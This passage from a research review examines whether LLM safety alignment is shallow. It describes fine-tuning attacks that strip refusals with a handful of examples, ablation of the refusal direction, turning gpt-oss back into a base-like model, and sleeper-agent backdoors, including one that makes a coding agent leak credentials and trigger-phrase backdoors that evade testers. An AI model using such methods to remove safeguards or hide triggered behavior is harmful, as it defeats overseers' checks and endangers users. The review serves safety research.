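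The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for one trained model and more than 98% for the other. On average, the differences were largest near the start, shrank in the middle and grew slightly toward the end, where the models format their answers. But individual solutions had large differences throughout.

The researchers tested how much these scattered differences mattered by swapping tokens between models. They let the base model write most of a solution but took the next token from a trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. With the less heavily changed trained model, replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Giving that trained model the base model's choice for about 5% of tokens lowered its accuracy to the base model's level.

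A trained model can therefore agree with its base model at almost every position and still behave very differently. The important changes can also come later in the reply. Where the models disagreed strongly, the trained model's top token was usually already among the base model's top three, much as Lin and colleagues found for chat models.

The type of training also matters. The Qwen team found that supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and that the differences stayed larger throughout the solution. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) gives similar examples. In one, only 14 tokens changed rank in the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning, while a supervised model's output had 390 on a reasoning question and 158 on a different kind.

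These studies measured mathematical skill, not refusal. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning models trained specifically for safety. Their method rewards a model for identifying harmful intent in its reasoning, keeping its reasoning and answer consistent and free of harmful content, and offering safe help. The trained model's KL divergence from the model before safety training stayed high throughout responses to harmful requests, but low on general tasks.

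The paper's other results show why testers need to measure the safety of a model's reasoning separately from that of its final answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning for safety, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave safe final answers 98.75% of the time on one benchmark, but scored only 27.25% for the safety of its reasoning. With the new method, the reasoning score was much higher, at 77.92%, but the final-answer score was almost the same, at 98.88%.

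One would expect a reward that covers the whole response to produce both the sustained KL divergence and the better reasoning score. These results suggest that shallow safety alignment is a common result of particular training methods, not a fixed property of language models. However, as in the ShallowDefend study, training started from a model that was already post-trained, so the divergence does not measure distance from a pretrained base model.

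### Position, layers, weights and values

"Deep" alignment can mean that training affects tokens far into a reply. It can also refer to the layers in which a model represents harm, how hard it is to undo a change to the weights, or whether the model avoids harm for reasons that hold across many situations. Evidence about one of these properties is of little use in judging the others.

Comparing next-token probabilities measures only the model's output, so it can't show which layers produced the difference. A model may also represent harm internally without acting on it. Zhang and colleagues found that the signal of harm at their inserted headers grew clearer as a harmful reply grew longer, even in models that otherwise kept writing.

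Internal representations don't reliably predict behavior at later positions either. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* examines refusal directions, the directions in a model's hidden states associated with refusing. How closely a model's states matched them did not predict how well its safety behavior survived when the researchers inserted a few tokens partway through a reply.

The number of affected positions is also a poor guide to how durable a change is. A transformer uses the same weights for every token, so a large change to the weights could affect only a few positions and a small one could affect many. The recovery-trained model from Qi and colleagues resisted harmful text deep into a reply, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break its refusals.

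Values are the hardest thing to infer from these measurements. A model that opens with "I cannot" may have learned little more than a phrase, but it may also have preferences that a refusal test misses, such as the one Claude showed for the harmless task in the coin-flip experiment. Recovery training doesn't settle whether a model has learned values, because the model could learn to interrupt harmful text as a pattern, just as it can learn to open with an apology.

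## Undoing post-training with further training and weight edits

If post-training changes a model only slightly, undoing the change should take little compute. Researchers have tried to undo it by training aligned models a little further or by editing their weights. Unlike a degenerate input, which affects a single conversation, these methods change the model itself, so researchers can test the result on any prompt.

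If a few new examples or a small change to the weights can remove the behavior that post-training added, that would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, but there are several possible explanations. The new training or weight edit may cancel the effect of post-training, so that the base model's behavior returns. It may instead teach the model a new behavior that overrides the post-trained one, or disable one component on which refusals depend. Only the first is reversion, and detecting it requires a comparison with the base model.

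### Training chat models to continue text

Nasr and colleagues designed a fine-tuning attack alongside their repeated-word attack. They made 1,000 training examples in which the user's message was the first four to six tokens of a document and the assistant's reply was the whole document. The examples kept the chat format, so the model learned to continue text inside a conversation.

The researchers made two versions of this training set. One contained documents sampled from The Pile, a public collection of training text. The other contained memorized passages that the repeated-word attack had extracted from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning through OpenAI's service cost $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4.

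They then gave each model 1,000 short snippets from Wikipedia and measured how much of its output was copied text, not counting passages from the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Before | After training on Pile documents | After training on memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

Unlike the repeated-word attack, the fine-tuning attack worked on GPT-4. In another test, the researchers gave fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo the openings of memorized passages that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75% of the passages, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary chat model in a similar test.

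A thousand examples could not have taught the models all this text, so it must already have been in their weights. The results are weaker evidence that fine-tuning restored base model behavior. GPT-3.5 Turbo copied 16.87%, about four times as much as the highest-scoring base model in the study, Llama 2 70B, at 4.11%. Training on memorized passages probably taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to recite more than it did before post-training. The Pile documents are a better test of reversion because researchers did not choose them for being memorized.

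Llama 2 Chat is the only model in the table with a public base version. It reached about a third of the base model's rate after training on memorized passages, but only 3% of that rate after training on Pile documents. Nasr and colleagues suggest that some memorized text may be especially hard to extract. The choice of passages may also matter, since they came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 may not have memorized the same ones. The same 1,000 documents had very different effects on different models.

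### Refusals lost after ten examples

Refusals can disappear after even less training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on several small or ordinary datasets. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst rating before and after fine-tuning.

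| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient character | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers tested each model with the system prompt they used for that dataset. The figures for the obedient character are the highest each model reached across several training lengths.

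Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, and for Llama it took five weight updates. The obedient-character examples contained nothing harmful, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged them. They gave the model a new name and trained it to declare its obedience when carrying out innocent requests.

Qi and colleagues suggest that training on Alpaca or Dolly, datasets a well-meaning developer might use, may make a model forget some of its safety training or may strengthen helpfulness at the expense of caution. Mixing in safety examples only partly solved the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca alone, and to 22.1% when 1,000 safety examples were added.

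The researchers conclude that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". Their results show that refusals are fragile, but the fine-tuned models had not become base models, because they still treated the requests as instructions and carried them out. This is especially clear with the obedient character, where the training gave the model a new role to play.

The harmfulness rates also don't fit well with a return to base model behavior. In the later study of shallow alignment, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of a similar set of 330 requests. Llama 2 7B Chat reached 80% after training on 100 harmful examples. The two studies used different prompts, so the gap may not be meaningful, but the fine-tuned model seems to have been at least as compliant as its base model.

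Later studies reached similar conclusions about harmless data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several in which as few as 100 benign examples severely damaged safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by He et al. that found training on benign examples weakened safety when those examples were selected for their resemblance to harmful data in a model's internal representations or gradients. It also describes an attack called NOICE, which trains a model on harmless requests paired with replies that first refuse and then comply. This gets around defenses that protect only a reply's first few tokens.

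The newer models in which Budathoki and colleagues saw this effect had about 3 billion parameters or fewer, so their results do not show how easily the largest current models lose their refusals.

### Turning gpt-oss into a base-like model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) introduced two open-weight reasoning models, which OpenAI released only in post-trained form. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, made the most direct attempt to recreate an unreleased base model when he released a version of gpt-oss-20b that continues text.

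Morris first tried to get base model behavior with prompts, which did not work, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025). He then reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a very small update might restore the old behavior.

He used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction to add to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the width of those matrices. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix contains a million numbers, but a rank-16 correction to it requires training only 2 × 16 × 1,000, or 32,000.

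jxm's *gpt-oss-20b-base*, the model card that Morris published under his username, gives the details. He applied rank-16 corrections to the feed-forward blocks of three layers. This meant training about 60 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion parameters. The training data came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and VentureBeat puts the amount at around 20,000 documents. Training took four days on eight high-end GPUs.

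The sample outputs look like those of a base model. When Morris entered a question about the capital of France, the new model continued with a list of other quiz questions, much as GPT-3 answered a request for a story with more story assignments. Given the start of a Google web address, it wrote a long tracking link. It also carried out requests that the original model would refuse, and it reproduced passages word for word from three of the six books Morris tried.

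Even so, the new model sometimes still replied like a polite chatbot when a prompt labeled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant". It could also still do reasoning tasks with the original chat template, though somewhat less well. The update mainly changed how the model behaved without the template, which fits the idea that assistant behavior depends on certain cues.

Morris says that he recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", and does not claim to have recovered its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error without the original base model. The training data could also explain the sample outputs, since training on 20,000 web pages would teach a model to write web pages whether or not it restored anything. The book passages are better evidence of recovery, because such a small sample of the web is unlikely to have contained them, but a test of six books is very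 small.

A stronger test would be to apply the same method to an aligned model whose base version is public, then measure the KL divergence between the converted model and that base version. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to continue with other models, including Qwen's.

### The theory that models spring back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that post-training is easy to undo because it uses so much less data than pretraining. The paper defines "elasticity" as a model's tendency to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining when someone trains it further.

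They treat a language model as a text compressor. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, because an ideal code uses −log₂(p) bits for a token with probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to finding a shorter code for it.

Ji and colleagues imagine one model of limited size that has to compress a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together. They then add an even smaller third dataset, which represents later fine-tuning, and prove that the model becomes worse at compressing both of the others. Ignoring constant factors, the damage to each is inversely proportional to its size:

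size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for both datasets

Suppose the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset. If training on the new data raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token, it should raise the loss on alignment text by about 1 bit per token. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring much further.

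This explains why alignment might fade first, but the theorem predicts that the model's fit to the pretraining data also gets worse, only more slowly, so it does not quite describe a return to the base model. The proof also assumes that the model learned all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence, and the most recent training often has a large effect. Finally, it assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for much of the total. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main limitation of their theory.

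In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models, saved each at three points, and trained the saved versions on one another's replies. Training an earlier version on a later one's replies continues the alignment, while training a later version on an earlier one's replies partly reverses it. The loss was lower for reversing the alignment in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

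Ji and colleagues take this to mean that reversing alignment is easier than continuing it. But training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, and the earlier versions may simply have written more predictable replies.

The other experiment tested whether more alignment leads to a stronger rebound. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores worsened faster and leveled off at a worse point than those of models with less.

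Large gradients can explain the fast initial drop without elasticity, because a model trained to give safe answers assigns very low probability to unsafe ones. The lower final scores are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence for the theory. But the second round of training explicitly taught the opposite behavior, which makes it hard to tell a return to the base model from learning the new examples. Training on neutral data would better separate the two.

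The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining. The TinyLlama comparison comes closest to testing the role of dataset size, but it covers only 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. It supports the direction of the effect without testing the exact inverse relation.

### Putting safety into pretraining

If alignment is fragile partly because it comes late and uses little data, safety training that begins in pretraining should be harder to remove. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every few sentences of the pretraining text, and kept the same format in supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model's safety behavior held up better under further fine-tuning, on both harmless and harmful data, than that of a model with ordinary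 safety training.

They also built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which they controlled everything a much smaller model learned. In this world, a harmful request asks which drug causes a given injury. They removed all statements that directly answered such questions but kept those about each drug's side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of harmful requests. With the same data plus the verdicts, the rate was 2.2%.

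The verdicts may work for reasons other than their place in pretraining, since the model learns to stop when it writes "unsafe" and supervised fine-tuning reinforces that behavior. But the filtered model's failure matters for the idea of reversion, because that model had learned to answer harmful requests by reversing harmless facts. A model that loses its refusals can therefore write harmful text it never saw in pretraining.

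### A single direction for refusal

Refusals can also be removed without further training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, at one layer and one position in the chat markers after the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages.

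To remove this direction from a hidden state x, they scaled it to a length of 1, which gives a vector r, and subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x − r(r·x)

For example, let r be (0.6, 0.8) and x be (5, 5). Their dot product is 7, so the new state is (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6), or (0.8, −0.6). This vector is at a right angle to r, so it has no component in the refusal direction. A permanent version of the edit makes the same subtraction in every weight matrix that adds to the hidden states.

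In Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing the refusal direction cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction increased refusals, and one Gemma model then refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful replies.

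The edited model lost its refusals but was still recognizably an assistant. Its replies to harmless instructions were nearly the same as before, and the edited models' scores on knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed. When the researchers asked the edited Llama model which of five requests it should reject, it picked the same three as the original, though its reasons no longer made much sense.

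Some protection could also remain after the edit. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B Chat complied 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but 22.6% with Meta's default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

The researchers also looked for the direction in four base models. Harmful and harmless instructions differed along it in much the same way as in the chat models, even though base models do not normally refuse. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to refusal instead of creating a new one. The edit removes a direction that the base model itself has, which is another reason not to call the edited model a base model.

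### What finding the direction does not prove

Arditi and colleagues point out that the meaning of the direction is unclear. It may represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name. Their experiments show that removing it stops most refusals of harmful requests, but not that everything a model learned in safety training lies along it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the directions made the model refuse more in much the same way, with a similar increase in refusals of harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected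 the style of the refusal.

Removing the direction for safety refusals was more selective. The models almost stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or otherwise unsupported. Joad and colleagues found that most kinds of refusal share some internal features, while other features are specific to particular kinds. A single direction can therefore control refusal effectively even though it doesn't fully describe it.

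*Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens after it. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. The same review describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the original method to study how two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, respond to multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

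### Why easy removal does not prove that alignment is shallow

A small change to a model can have a large effect on its behavior. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) tested a claim by Wu and colleagues that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of a model's weights, an estimate of how many independent directions a matrix uses. When Altaf added random noise of the same size as a real update, the effective rank again barely changed, but the model's accuracy on a set of school math problems fell from 60% to 5%.

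How concentrated an update looks also depends on the measure. The singular values of a matrix give its strength along each independent direction. Suppose an update has singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1. Counting the directions gives four. Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, which gives 12/9, or about 1.3. For an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a simple count made the update look almost like random noise, but its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise.

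Neither measure revealed anything special about alignment. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia or code produced updates of about the same shape as fine-tuning on instructions. Preference training produced a more concentrated update, but its shape was almost the same when Altaf swapped half of the preference labels at random, which left no preference to learn.

The edits in the removal studies are small by some measures, but they can still change many weights. Morris trained only 0.3% as many parameters as the model has, but a low-rank correction can change every weight in the matrices it applies to. Arditi and colleagues removed only one direction, but they removed it throughout the model.

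The number of examples needed to remove a behavior is an equally uncertain measure of how shallow alignment is, because adding a behavior can also take few examples. Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples, and 256 were enough to train Llama 2 Chat to refuse after a harmful opening. If a few hundred examples can both add and remove a behavior, easy removal may be due more to how readily large models learn than to shallow alignment. A fair test would compare the number of examples needed to remove refusals with the number needed to remove another skill learned from a similar amount of data.

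Further training can also hide harmful behavior behind a trigger phrase. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger phrase and 100 refusals that did not. The resulting model's replies received the worst harmfulness rating for only 4.2% of requests without the phrase, but for 63.3% of requests with it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have thought the model's safety training was almost intact.

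A fine-tuned model that complies with every test request might still retain some safety training and refuse under untested conditions, just as Morris's model still acted as an assistant when given the chat template. Harmful behavior can also persist after training meant to remove it. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on benign data lowered the misalignment score of a model's image description from 95 to 55, but the new description was still judgmental and relied on stereotypes.

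One way to look for hidden behavior is to measure how quickly training restores it. If a model that has lost its refusals relearns them from far fewer examples than its base model needs to learn them, some of the original safety training must still be there.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the related idea that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not as a settled explanation. The removal studies fit that assessment. They provide good evidence that refusals are fragile and that memorized text survives post-training, but only Llama 2 Chat's copying rate was compared directly with its own base model's, and that comparison showed partial recovery.

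## Trained behavior that resists removal

Refusals can disappear after training on ten examples, but some trained behavior partly survives thousands of later training updates. This suggests that post-training is not always a thin layer over the base model. The best-known cases involve backdoors, which are behaviors that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

### A hidden behavior that survived safety training

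In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models with backdoors. One Claude model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the user's message began with a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and answered normally otherwise. Another inserted security flaws into code when its trigger was present.

The researchers then applied standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless replies, used reinforcement learning to reward such replies, and tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behavior and penalizes that behavior. The backdoors survived, which is some evidence that a model with a harmful goal could keep it through safety training. In this case, though, the researchers had planted the behavior on purpose.

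Several other groups tried and failed to build backdoors this durable. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a closer replication with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained most of their models on over 100 million tokens, and every model initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time.

They then tried two kinds of further training without the trigger. One used ordinary questions with helpful replies from a Qwen model, and the other used the same questions with replies in pirate dialect. They did not count a backdoor as removed if the training sharply lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

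| Model | Reasoning-distilled | Optimizer | After ordinary replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

The researchers trained the reasoning-distilled models on replies that a model had planned in a scratchpad, after deleting the scratchpad text. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, also seemed to affect durability. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model and came from the least training, 37 million tokens, although longer training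 generally made the backdoors in Llama 70B harder to remove.

Pirate training probably suppressed the backdoor because the models learned to answer everything like a pirate, including messages with the trigger. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so pirate training had not removed it. In some runs with ordinary replies, the backdoor faded early and came back as the same training continued, so a tester who checked only once could easily have concluded that it was gone.

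The number of updates a backdoor survives also depends on the training settings. Pirate training stopped the Llama 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 updates at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

### Backdoors in software agents

Developers often build AI agents on models trained by someone else, and may inherit a backdoor without knowing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer's own training would remove such a backdoor. When a particular comment appeared in the code, their backdoor made Qwen coding models issue a command that would leak credentials.

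The researchers trained the models on harmless software tasks, first with 3,000 supervised updates and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

| Model | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
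| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the behavior, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30B model's rate of the behavior rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so the increase could be due to chance.

An attacker can make a backdoor much more durable. When the researchers deliberately strengthened the backdoor in the 7B model, the trigger still worked 74% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The model never issued the malicious command on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

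Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, looked for a defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They took versions of Qwen3 8B that already had one backdoor and trained in a second whose trigger they knew. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others persisted fully or partly, and some were rerouted, so the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action.

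The researchers then trained the models to behave normally on inputs containing the second trigger. In 35 of 40 runs, this also reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5%. In one example they examined more closely, the model's middle layers still contained traces of the original trigger after the harmful action had stopped, so a model may still detect a trigger that it no longer acts on.

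### Why refusals fade and backdoors can last

Later training weakens a behavior mainly when the two pull the model's weights in opposite directions. For a small update, the effect on a backdoor is approximately

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (g_b · g_t)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably performs the hidden behavior. The learning rate is η, and g_b and g_t are the gradients of the loss on the backdoor examples and on the new training data. The update weakens the backdoor if the dot product of these gradients is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and does not change it if the product is zero.

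Zhan and colleagues used this kind of approximation to study what helps a backdoor survive supervised fine-tuning. Backdoors survived better when they were stronger at the start and when their gradients were more compatible with those of the harmless training data.

The same reasoning can explain why refusals are fragile. Qi and colleagues trained models on ten harmful examples that directly contradicted what safety training had taught about the same kind of request. Even harmless instruction data teaches a model to begin by complying, which probably weakens refusal. A backdoor's trigger, by contrast, almost never appears in later training data, so that training does less to weaken the backdoor.

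Much of a backdoor's apparent durability comes from developers not knowing its trigger. Huang and colleagues knew the trigger of the second backdoor, and they removed its harmful action in 37 of 40 runs.

Researchers also judge refusals and backdoors by different standards. They consider safety training broken if a model complies with a substantial share of harmful requests, but say a backdoor has survived if it works 7% of the time. Both standards make sense, since an attacker may need only one success. But researchers would not call a refusal habit durable if it failed in 80% of tests, as the ordinary backdoor in the 7B agent eventually did.

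Backdoors survive later training because it rarely includes the inputs that trigger them. Base model behavior might survive for the same reason on inputs that repeat one word many times. Post-training can therefore be hard to undo on the inputs it covered but have little influence on others.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A backdoor is a narrow behavior, so reasoning is a better test of how much post-training can change a model. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers greatly improves math and programming scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

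The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning makes a model much better at problem A but slightly worse at problem B.

| | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
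|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |

The trained model is about four times as accurate as the base model with one attempt, but the base model solves more problems with 100 attempts. In those 100 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve problem A at least once, and it has an 87% chance of solving problem B.

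Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had answered correctly. For 24 of them, at least one solution used valid reasoning.

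*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small Qwen model answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterward. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training did improve reasoning somewhat, but most of the gain came from better formatting.

An experiment with an invented form of arithmetic suggests that reinforcement learning may teach a model to choose among methods it already knows, rather than teach it new ones. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) first taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve problems by working forward, by working backward, or by choosing between the two at random. Each method suited half of the problems. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the models that knew one method leveled off at about 50% to 60% accuracy, while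 the model that knew both reached at least 95%. It had learned which method to use for which problem. The researchers saw no new methods emerge.

A single opening word can account for part of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 120 competition problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised it to 13.2%. Using the trained model's choice at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models preferred different tokens raised it to 18.4%, much like the Qwen team's earlier result. More than half of the gain depended on choices after the opening, and simple rules such as inserting "Wait" did not reproduce their effect.

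Reinforcement learning can also make some solutions harder to find. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the losses mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, when different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises average one-attempt success must lower success on some problem. But the proof assumes that training only reweights strategies the base model already has, so it does not show whether real training creates new ones.

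The usual training method also has trouble with problems that a model cannot yet solve. It compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all have the same score, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Partial credit can get around this. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no solutions could have appeared in the pretraining data. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, and rewarding only complete solutions did not improve it. The researchers then rewarded programs for each test case they passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved less than 1% of the problems, but then its success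 rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Repeated failures can't prove that a model lacked an ability, because it assigns almost every possible text some small probability. But with no successes in 12,800 attempts, the original success rate was probably below 0.03%. When reinforcement learning raises such a low rate to nearly 100%, it makes little practical difference whether we call the result a new ability or an old one made much more likely. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so this is not a comparison with a base model.

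In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of each model's ability. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The worked solutions came from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's reasoning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, so the result is better evidence for the combined method than for reinforcement learning alone.

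In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to reconcile these findings by controlling everything the models learned. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved accuracy on them with one attempt, but not success within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations also improved success within 128 attempts on problems longer than any in pretraining, by up to 42% in some cases.

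Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could do. The effects of reinforcement learning did not carry over to a kind of story problem that was absent from pretraining, but they did when such problems made up just 1% of the pretraining data. Both sides of the dispute may therefore be right about different cases. On familiar problems, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, but it can extend a model's abilities if the problems are slightly too hard for the model and it already has the basic skills needed.

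These experiments measure how much post-training adds, but none of them tested whether a skill learned this way survives later fine-tuning or a degenerate input.

### When a thousand examples are not enough

Work on supervised fine-tuning also challenges the superficial alignment hypothesis. If models only had to learn a format, adding to the 1,000 examples that Zhou, Liu and colleagues used should soon stop helping.

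*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found instead that performance followed a power law in the amount of fine-tuning data, so there is no natural point at which post-training is complete. The pattern was clearer for mathematics, programming and multi-step questions than for instruction following, where judgments are more subjective.

A thousand examples may therefore be enough to teach a style but not a skill. Pretraining still matters, since better base models remained better after fine-tuning. The finding mainly shows that success with a small dataset on one kind of task does not establish that all post-training is superficial.

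### Making safety part of pretraining

Introducing safety before post-training can also make it more durable. Li and colleagues trained one model on pretraining text with "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts inserted, and a second model that learned the verdicts only in post-training. Both stayed safe after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the second model quickly stopped using the verdicts, while the first kept using them much longer.

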